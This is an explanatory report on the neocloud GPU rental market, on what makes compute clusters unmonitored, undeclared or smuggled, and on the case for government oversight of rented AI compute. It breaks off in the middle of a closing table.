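# Unmonitored compute clusters and the governance of neocloud GPU fleets

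## What neoclouds are and how GPU clusters are rented

Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out the chips that run artificial intelligence. They buy chips by the thousand, put them into data centres and rent them out over a network, either by the hour or under contracts that can run for years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the same kinds of chips as one line of business among many. The name "neocloud" came into use in October 2024, when *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) described the new companies for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry.

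These fleets are hard to govern because they are rented, so the owner of a chip usually does not decide what it computes. A government that wants to know who is training powerful AI models, or to keep advanced chips from certain countries, can start from hardware sales. It has much less information once the buyer rents the hardware to a second company, which may rent it to a third. The phrase "unmonitored cluster" covers several different situations, from a server whose operator cannot see what it is running to a whole site that no authority knows about.

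### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

An accelerator is a chip built for AI that can multiply and add far more numbers at once than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators in rented fleets are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for all their chips to work on one job.

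Developers use clusters for training and inference. To train a model, the chips process large amounts of data, often for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers and constantly exchanging results. Inference means using a finished model to answer requests. One copy of a model may need only one or a few servers, so inference is easier to spread across sites than training.

Patel and Nishball describe three separate networks in a cluster of H100s, the Nvidia GPU that became the industry's benchmark. A back-end network carries traffic between GPUs, typically at 3,200 gigabits a second per eight-GPU server. A front-end network, at 200 to 400 gigabits a second, connects the servers to the internet and to the storage that holds training data. A slow management network lets the operator reinstall a server's operating system and read its temperature, fan speed and power draw.

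A bare count of chips is a poor measure of a cluster, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. When the results differ between bit lengths, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

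Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI computing exists and who holds it, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips, a chip's H100-equivalent is its TPP divided by 15,832. Both measures are based on chip specifications, and actual performance depends on the workload.

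### From the chip maker to the end user

Patel and Nishball treat a cluster of 1,024 H100s as typical for a young neocloud. Such a cluster has 128 servers with eight GPUs each.

Nvidia designs the chips and has considerable influence over who gets them. According to a legal guide to GPU rental on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, members of Nvidia's "Cloud Partner" scheme get priority when supply is short. They must have cloud or managed services as their main business and deploy the chips in approved environments. Nvidia has also invested directly in several neoclouds.

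The chips usually arrive inside servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro. In 2024 such a server cost about $270,000 on a first quote, or $256,400 for a buyer who knew which parts to leave out. At the lower price, the 128 servers come to roughly $33 million before networking. If the servers cross a border, an importer may obtain the licences. Already at this stage, chip vendors' sales records may not identify the company that will run the chips, because vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which, as Epoch AI points out, can be a server assembler.

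According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, the legal owner of the GPUs is usually a special purpose vehicle, a company created only to hold the chips and the customer contract. The neocloud manages this company. If the neocloud defaults, the lenders can take control of the vehicle and collect the customer's payments themselves. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* explains that chips make up at least half of the money a project needs and lose value as they age, so banks prefer to lend against assured revenue from a highly rated buyer rather than against the hardware. This makes it hard for newcomers to enter the market, because they need a signed customer to borrow money and often need chips to sign a customer.

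CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, has about $46.9 billion of debt, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). In its results for the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported net interest expense of $846 million, or 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue. Customers also provide financing. In the same results, CoreWeave said it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that at Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, prepayments on third-quarter contracts exceeded the related capital spending, so customers on those terms have in effect paid for machines that another company owns.

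A separate company generally owns the building. Measured AI's newsletter piece *Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CoreWeave operated from 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them. It also finds that converted bitcoin miners are among the sector's main landlords. A landlord contracts to supply space, power and cooling, and does not need to know what the servers compute.

The operator installs the servers, keeps them working and sells access. The owner and operator are usually part of the same corporate group, but Nebius has begun to separate the two roles. Under its "asset-light" model, partners pay for the computing capacity while Nebius supplies the architecture and the cloud platform. Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) puts Nebius's revenue from the first phase at roughly $325 million.

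An operator may rent to a tenant through a broker, which owns no GPUs. Some brokers help an owner set up a cluster and find customers for it, while others run a marketplace where many owners list their machines. Patel and Nishball say the end customer may not be able to see how large the broker's cut is.

The tenant contracts for a number of GPUs of a stated model over a stated period, with a promised level of uptime. The guide on Mondaq lists the other usual clauses, on late delivery, price adjustment, changes in regulation and early termination. Some contracts also include step-in rights, which let the tenant take over running the service if the provider fails.

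The chain can extend beyond the tenant. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. An insurer that sends documents to a model on Microsoft's cloud could therefore be using a chip in a building owned by a former bitcoin miner. Microsoft would rent that chip from a neocloud, which would manage it for a special purpose vehicle. Each company has a contract with its neighbours in the chain, and none needs to know the whole chain.

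### Forms of rental

Rentals differ in how long the tenant commits and how much of the machine it controls. Tenants with large, long contracts tend to have more control, since a company that rents thousands of GPUs for several years usually has engineers who want to run them their own way. But a startup may rent bare servers for a month, and a large bank may sign a long contract for a service that gives it no direct access to the servers.

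The longest rentals reserve whole sites or large parts of them. Meta's 2025 contract with CoreWeave runs for six years and could be worth up to $14.2 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can also reserve clusters for shorter terms. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, checked whether providers offered terms of one, three and six months and of one, two and three years (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). On-demand rental is by the hour with no commitment, and "spot" rental is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, lists hourly prices from about a cent for a small workstation card to $6.22 for Nvidia's GB200.

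Marketplaces are at the bottom of that range. A customer there often gets a single machine from an owner it knows nothing about. Some of the users Nanos and his colleagues interviewed compared the experience to Russian roulette, mostly because drivers, disks and connections failed. Machines from scattered owners also lack a shared back-end network, so they are poorly suited to training a large model, though they can do plenty of inference. Short rentals also come, less visibly, from venture capital funds that buy clusters for the companies they invest in. Patel and Nishball found such funds lending out 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for short periods, well below market price, in exchange for equity.

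Short rentals of any size had become hard to find by the autumn of 2026. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) said that GPU supply had "gone to zero". CoreWeave told investors that it had raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, which compounds to 37.5%. When supply is this tight, most large blocks of capacity go to customers who committed to them beforehand, and an unknown new customer would struggle to get several thousand GPUs at short notice.

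Cloud services differ in how much of the software the customer controls. In software as a service, the provider runs everything. In platform as a service, the customer manages its own applications and data. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing hardware and has significant control over what runs on it. Customers have the most control with bare-metal rental, where they get whole servers to themselves and choose even the operating system. In the GPU business, these categories correspond to roughly four products.

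| What the tenant rents | What the tenant controls | What the provider still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference service: answers from a model, with a price per unit of text | Its requests and data, and often the choice of model | The model, the software and all the hardware |
| Managed cluster: GPUs with job-scheduling software in place | Its code, data and models, and the jobs it submits | The scheduler, health checks and usually the operating system |
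| Virtual machines: servers behind a software layer that can divide them | The operating system inside its virtual machine and everything above it | The dividing layer and the hardware |
| Bare metal: whole servers for one tenant | All software on the servers | The hardware, the links between servers and the management network |

The products at the top of the table are growing. Nebius's managed inference platform, Token Factory, was approaching annual revenue of several hundred million dollars in late 2026, according to Zacks. Its customers send text and get text back, and Nebius decides which chips to use. On a managed cluster, the provider is somewhat less involved in the work but can still see a lot about it. Under the ClusterMAX checklist, the provider should supply dashboards that show how busy each GPU's arithmetic units are, how much data crosses the network and how much power each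 server draws.

A provider that rents out bare metal gives up most of this. Patel and Nishball report that neoclouds hand over bare servers "in many cases". They advise new companies to save money by leaving out the network processors that cloud providers use to manage virtual machines, since bare-metal tenants don't need them. A tenant with full control of its servers can also divide them up and rent out the pieces, if its contract allows. The provider then knows only the tenant, while the tenant's customers use the chips.

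### The size of the sector

SemiAnalysis keeps the most detailed list of providers, which had 124 names in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026), a news item from December 2026, gives a round figure of 200, so the total has probably not changed much since. None of these figures counts only neoclouds. The SemiAnalysis list also includes hyperscalers (the largest general cloud and platform companies), marketplaces and state-backed projects. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 84 providers in its 2025 ratings cover 95% of the market by volume, which would leave about 5% for the other 125.

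CoreWeave is far larger than the other neoclouds. It had about 590 megawatts of active power in September 2025 and over 1.7 gigawatts a year later, with contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts in all. Cloud companies tend to publish their power capacity rather than their chip counts, but one can be roughly converted to the other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts would be about 1.5 million. The true figure may well be higher, because much of what CoreWeave added in 2026 will be newer hardware that does more per watt. Nebius is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue rose 571% in a year, to $981 million in the third quarter of 2026, and it had $38.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

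These fleets are modest compared with the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter item on the same dataset puts their share at "about two-thirds", up from around 60%. The most likely explanation is loose rounding, since both newsletter figures are lower and the item links to the full data page for details. The 71% figure is the better one to use because it also agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which gives the share as over 70%.

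That leaves 29% for everyone else. Chinese companies hold a little over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips, and xAI's two large sites in Memphis held close to 3%. About a fifth of the total remains, or some 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Neoclouds share this remainder with national laboratories, ordinary companies that buy their own chips, and unidentified owners. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the largest group in it. CoreWeave alone had 850 megawatts at the time, which would be about 0.8 million H100-equivalents by the ratio above.

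Patel and Nishball expected in 2024 that neoclouds would grow to more than a third of total demand for GPUs. There was little sign of this in ownership by the end of 2025, when the share outside the five hyperscalers had fallen, partly because hyperscalers also build their own chips. Hyperscalers have a weaker position in Nvidia's sales alone. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. The other half came from a much wider group of buyers, including neoclouds.

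### Who uses the capacity

Ownership figures don't show who rents the chips. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that rents them out, so a cluster that CoreWeave runs for OpenAI appears as CoreWeave's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Hyperscalers also rent computing capacity. Microsoft was already spending about $200 million a month with neoclouds in 2024, and Meta has signed cloud contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* predicts that hyperscalers will keep using outside capacity while they build more of their own.

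Meta and OpenAI account for much of CoreWeave's order backlog. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the company reported a backlog of $55.6 billion, including a contract with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion and total commitments from OpenAI of up to $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). Together these come to about two-thirds of the backlog, but the real share was probably somewhat lower, because both figures are maximums and CoreWeave may already have delivered part of OpenAI's order. CoreWeave also reported a sixth contract with a hyperscaler it did not name.

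CoreWeave has been trying to diversify its customers. Its largest customer made up about 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025, about 50% by the middle of the year and no more than about 35% in the autumn, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, and the company now lists banks, biomedical researchers and software firms among its customers. It also says that nine of the ten leading model developers use it, so it could still depend heavily on a dozen AI companies even as it relies less on any single customer.

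A major AI lab can also quickly become a cloud provider to its competitors. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026, by then part of SpaceX, it agreed to rent Anthropic the entire site, some 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for as much as $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well.

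Neocloud fleets are therefore "outside the major labs" in the sense that other companies own and run the hardware, but the major labs are often the ones using it. Even so, others use much of the compute in operation. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the total if 16 million were in operation by then, or about half if chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes in its main scenario and only 12 million were running. The rest runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers' models, openly published models that anyone can host, and scientific work.

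Much less is publicly known about smaller tenants. In 2024, most of the smaller neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs each or were still waiting for their first, and the typical neocloud cluster had 2,048 or fewer. Demand at that scale comes largely from private companies. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) describes it as common by April 2026 for highly valued startups to run thousands of GPUs around the clock. Neither startups nor most of the companies that rent to them file quarterly reports. A large part of neocloud capacity serves publicly known tenants, but the typical provider on SemiAnalysis's list is a small firm whose customers are known to few people outside it.

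## What "unmonitored" means for a GPU cluster

People use "unmonitored" for both secret data centres and well-known ones whose tenants keep their work private. The two have little in common, so it helps to replace the word with six questions. Does anyone outside know the cluster exists? Where is it? Who owns the chips? Who rents them? What kind of jobs do the tenants run? What do those jobs produce?

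Outsiders often know one fact about a group of chips, such as its location or owner, without knowing the others. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of large AI data centres includes a site at Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents, but the columns for its owner and user are blank. Google's ownership of its chips is well known, but outsiders can place only some of them in a particular building.

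### Who can answer each question

| Question | Who knows through business or contract | What law adds | What public researchers can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cluster exist? | The operator, the landlord and the power supplier; the chip maker knows of a sale, but not always of a cluster | Permits tell a local authority that a data centre is there | Most of the largest sites, few of the small ones |
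| Where is it? | The operator and the landlord | The same permits give an address | Sites with an estimated 46% of AI computing capacity in December 2026 |
| Who owns the chips? | The operator and its lenders; the chip maker knows its direct buyers and estimates the rest | Listed companies describe their fleets to investors | Named owners for about 78% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 |
| Who rents them? | The operator knows its own tenant, and each reseller knows its own customer | Listed companies disclose their largest contracts | Announced deals; the arrangement at a given site is often secret |
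| What kind of job do they run? | The tenant, and in part the operator | Very little | Guesses from the tenant's identity |
| What does the job produce? | The tenant, and the provider if it sells an inference service | Duties on developers of the largest models in the EU | Whatever the developer publishes |

Operators already collect most of this information to bill customers and keep their machines running. They record chip-hours, the types of chip each customer gets, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable for oversight today but points out two gaps. No provider can see what its customers do at another provider, and a company that runs chips on its own premises leaves no record with any provider.

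Because chip makers often sell to server assemblers, they have to estimate who ends up with the chips. Nvidia says in its annual report, quoted in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. For example, it estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue it books from Taiwan-based companies comes from end customers in the United States and Europe.

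The law is most useful for establishing that a data centre exists and where it is, through rules unrelated to AI. Data centres normally keep diesel generators for power cuts. These pollute the air, so in the United States the builder usually needs an air-quality permit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, the permit applications often give the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Many local governments publish them online, but practice varies across the United States and even more elsewhere. Securities law is the best legal source for identifying owners and tenants, but because it exists to protect investors, it does not cover companies that have no investors to inform.

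Few legal duties cover the job or what it produces. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. Both arrangements concern a model and its developer, so neither requires a neocloud to describe what a cluster does, even if it rents the cluster out for years. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' self-reported computing figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

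### How much hardware public researchers can account for

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much hardware could escape an international agreement on AI. They write for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. They report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of them. These figures are useful, but their units and dates need some care.

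The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the computing capacity vendors had sold through the end of 2025. The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents can differ greatly for a single owner. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs installed at that date, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

"Trace" is also a strong word for what Epoch AI does. It estimates total sales, mostly from the chip makers' revenue, and divides the total among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures, without following individual chips to their destinations. For instance, it puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue at 21% because two sets of analysts put it near that level. The 15.7 million appears to cover just seven companies. The five American hyperscalers' 71% comes to 14.3 million,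 and CoreWeave and xAI add roughly 1.4 million between them.

The 15% is older than the total beside it. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which in November of that year covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered by then. Set against 20.2 million, the same sites would hold about 12%. Epoch AI's coverage has since grown a great deal:

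| Date of estimate | Share of AI computing capacity at identified sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15% | 13 sites, all in the United States |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% | 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, against 20.2 million sold through 2025 |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% | 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% | 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% |

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure was therefore out of date when their paper appeared, and anyone who repeats it now understates what outsiders know by a factor of about three. On its *AI data centers* page, the source of the September figure, Epoch AI attributes the wider coverage to an expansion of its research. The December interval is very wide, though, and it is quite possible that public researchers have located only a third of the world's capacity.

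Much of the rest is missing for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and says it misses many below 100 megawatts, which may add up to a lot of computing power. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, even if they have since filled up with AI chips. It knows the United States better than other countries. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips, have no obvious cooling fans on the outside and are hard to assess from above. Some chips counted as sold have no site yet because they are still at a server factory or waiting for a building to get power.

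### Why "no known owner" does not mean hidden

In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, about 4.5 million H100-equivalents are outside the seven named companies. Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as one group, have 1.12 million of these, and the remaining 3.36 million are under "Other".

"Other" is a leftover category, perhaps mostly neoclouds, and many of its members are known. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, along with "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States support in the national interest. Nvidia made about 15% of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Epoch AI is confident in its estimate for Tesla but puts the company under "Other" to keep its charts readable.

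Koopmanschap and Barten describe the category as a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones, and judge that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster, but do not show how they get from 3.36 million to one million. The ceiling is also too high to rule out much. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster could be twice that size and still fall under the ceiling.

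Some of the capacity in "Other" is probably hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of American export controls. It assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI did not divert any of their purchases, and its figure for Chinese owners excludes smuggled chips. If both hold, the smuggled chips must be among the 3.36 million in "Other", and would make up between about a tenth and a half of them. The high end would mean a serious gap in enforcement, but most of the "Other" capacity would still belong to ordinary buyers that no researcher has listed.

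### Unwatched, undeclared, smuggled or merely unreported

Four descriptions of a cluster are easy to run together, and each has a different remedy.

A cluster is unmonitored if no public authority tracks what happens on it. AI hardware is normally unmonitored, and even a highly publicized cluster can be. To monitor clusters, a government needs the legal power to request information about them and staff who can interpret it.

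An undeclared cluster is one that somebody keeps secret from an authority entitled to know about it. Some papers call this "dark compute". A cluster can only be undeclared if a rule requires its owner to declare it. Under the kind of agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, a country would declare most of its existing chips when it joined, and the search for hidden capacity would focus on any it left out. No such agreement is in force, so for now the term mostly describes what would be an offence under a future one.

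"Smuggled" describes how chips reached their owner, not who knows about them now. The Chinese authorities could know about a data centre in China full of smuggled Nvidia chips, while a government could fill an undeclared site with chips it bought legally. The chips' location may also be unknown even when their buyer is known. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. If that is true, the sales records correctly named the owner but did not show where the chips went.

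The most common unmonitored cluster is a lawful one whose owner has no duty to report it and doesn't. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for companies that rented out very large clusters, with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast networking. A new order revoked it in January 2025, and the same clusters no longer had to be reported. A one-page form would be enough to monitor them, so inspectors and satellites would be unnecessary.

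### Four cases

The clusters CoreWeave rents to OpenAI and Meta are among the most visible private clusters. When it prepared to sell shares in March 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024, and it has reported its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the fleet installed at the end of 2025 to within about 3%, at 90% confidence. CoreWeave's biggest tenants are also publicly known, though not always for each site. Epoch AI's table lists Microsoft as the user of CoreWeave's Helios site but lists no user for the one in Denton, Texas.

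Denton had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, or roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision, well above the threshold in the revoked order. The federal duty that would have covered the cluster no longer exists. The cluster is lawful, and anyone can learn that it exists, where it is and who owns it, but its workload is unmonitored. CoreWeave has some idea from its own records of what kind of job is running, but only the tenant can say what the job produces.

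Suppose a smaller neocloud rents 2,000 GPUs to a broker, which rents them to a second broker, whose customer trains a model. The cluster's existence, location and owner are no harder to establish than before, but three parties now rent it, and the neocloud can name only the first. Its records may show 2,000 GPUs running at full load for six weeks under the name of a company that has never trained a model. An investigator would need records from the neocloud and both brokers, and the neocloud's customer checks would identify the real user only if each broker passed on what it had learned.

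Epoch AI's ownership data would not show any of this, because it counts rented chips under the cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) would not show it either, because its estimates cover only the five largest American developers, and the customer at the end of a chain of brokers is unlikely to be one of them. If that customer rents through several such chains at once, each neocloud has only part of the record. A regulator would have more trouble finding out who is training what in this case than at Denton, even though nobody has smuggled a chip or hidden a building.

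A private firm that runs its own chips in its own building has no tenant or landlord, so it alone can answer all six questions. The server manufacturer knows what it delivered, the power company knows how much electricity the site draws, and a local office may have a permit on file, but none of them has a business reason to combine this information. xAI reportedly built such a data centre in Atlanta, with about 12,000 GPUs, when it was still a private company. If those are H100s, they need less than 20 megawatts, far below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes good. Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's fleet also omits the Atlanta site and covers only the two big sites in Memphis. xAI need not have concealed anything, because its other sites are so large that the omission barely affects the total.

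Outsiders may also be unable to answer any of the six questions about a concealed state facility, but here the state is deliberately withholding the answers. Permits may not exist or may describe something else, and the state can forbid its suppliers to talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out when a state actively conceals them, though they add that one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than open research suggests.

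Such a facility is "undeclared" only if an agreement requires the state to declare it. The government that runs it knows about it, and other governments may spy to find out, but without an agreement they have no right to be told. The chips could be smuggled, bought legally through a front company or made at home. Only smuggling them would itself break export controls. If the state later signed an agreement to declare its AI hardware and left this building off the list, the facility would become undeclared even if its chips had not moved.

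## The argument for overseeing rented compute, and its weak points

Most of the clusters described so far are lawful and do ordinary work, so it isn't a problem in itself that no authority watches them. Anyone who wants governments to watch them needs an argument, and the usual one has four premises:

1. Some dangerous uses of AI need large amounts of compute (the field's word for computing power).
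2. Rented clusters can supply it.
3. The safeguards of AI developers do not reach those uses.
4. Oversight of compute would reveal or prevent enough of them to justify its cost.

All four premises have to be true of the same use, which is hard to meet because premises 1 and 3 tend not to hold together. Most of the uses that need the most compute are the work of large companies with their own safeguards, and most of the uses that nobody watches need little compute. An advocate who supports premise 1 with the training of the largest models, and premise 3 with criminals using a downloaded model, has not yet shown that oversight would help in either case.

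### Why compute, and what renting changes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy published data and algorithms, and talent is hard to measure. They argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies control its supply. Renting affects each of these properties differently.

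Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and cooling. Servers holding 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. In a rented fleet it does not identify the developer either, because many tenants can share a building and each can spread its work across several sites. Renting weakens detectability more than it weakens any of the other properties.

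Compute is excludable because a chip that is busy with one customer's job cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Renting arguably makes exclusion easier, because a cloud provider can cut off a tenant within a day, whereas a manufacturer can't easily take back chips it has sold to the wrong buyer. But the provider must first discover that it should not be serving the tenant, and the tenant may then go to another provider. Rented compute also remains quantifiable, since providers bill by the chip-hour, but each provider's records cover only its own customers.

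Supply is concentrated at the manufacturing stage. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Governments can exert a lot of control there, but that control weakens once a cloud company has bought the chips. SemiAnalysis lists some 200 providers, and a suspicious customer needs to find only one that will rent to them.

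In a rented fleet, the provider is the company best placed to measure use and exclude customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using that position to make providers intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They compare providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. A compute provider would secure its infrastructure, keep records of large users, verify certain facts about their work and cut off those who break the rules. The scheme also covers AI companies that run their own data centres, so developers could not avoid oversight by doing so.

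### Testing the premises

The evidence for premise 1 comes from training. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months for thirteen years, a 350-million-fold increase, because developers kept finding that more compute produced better models. If dangerous abilities come with general ability, they should appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

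Specialised models are the obvious counterexample. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A comparable model for designing pathogens would fall below any threshold set for chatbots. President Biden's executive order tried to address this with a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶, but regulators can set such thresholds only for dangers they have already thought of.

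Premise 1 also weakens over time. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a government that watches only large jobs may see a dangerous ability when it first appears but won't stop it from spreading later. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and want society to use its most powerful and most governable compute to build defences before the ability spreads. On that view, premise 1 is strong enough to justify a warning system but not a permanent ban.

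Premise 2 is hard to dispute for well-known customers such as Anthropic, which rents an entire site from a rival. It is less clear for unknown customers, who have trouble getting several thousand GPUs at once when supply is tight. But smaller clusters can still do a lot of computation. If a customer renting through two brokers runs 2,000 H100s for six weeks at 30% of their peak speed, the share that Sastry and colleagues assume in their estimates, and each chip peaks at 990 trillion operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and more than twenty times AlphaFold 2's.

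Whether premise 3 holds depends on who controls the model. When customers can reach a model only through its developer's service, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor the traffic and close accounts. These measures work to a degree. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The Institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system they tried. Premise 3 is therefore only partly true of people who misuse a well-guarded model through its developer, but fully true of a developer that has no safeguards, and of stolen models and models that anyone may download.

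Another reason Sastry and colleagues give for not relying on rules about how people use finished models is that a single copy runs on so few chips that nobody can reliably find all the copies. This is right, but it is also a problem for compute oversight, because a regulator who starts from the hardware will miss many of the copies too. Sastry and colleagues therefore focus mainly on development, where the jobs are large, and admit that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments.

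Premise 4 has the least evidence. Heim and colleagues think providers could work out whether a tenant's job is training or inference, and how much compute it has used, from data they largely have already. Providers could not tell what data went into a model, or whether its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data, so they could not distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Heim and colleagues would answer that a regulator could use the records to decide whom to question, and to connect a machine to a customer after something has gone wrong.

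It is unknown how much this would catch. The American order that first turned such duties into policy lasted less than fifteen months. Heim and colleagues also say that success depends on many countries joining, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. The burden could be small if the rules stay narrow, but objections about privacy and expense get stronger as thresholds come down. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, and that a customer would pay at least $100 million for the compute to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The second estimate looks too low, because the calculation in their footnote seems to be for a model of GPT-4's size, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The same assumptions give more than $500 million for 10²⁶, but at either price only large companies would have to report.

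Sastry and colleagues would reserve such controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Premise 4 could then be true even if oversight caught very few cases, provided those cases were serious enough.

### Four uses

The premises do better or worse depending on who is using the cluster and what for.

| Use | 1. Needs large compute | 2. Rented clusters can supply it | 3. Developers' safeguards miss it | 4. Oversight would catch enough |
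|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barred foreign developer trains a leading model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if providers learn who the final customer is |
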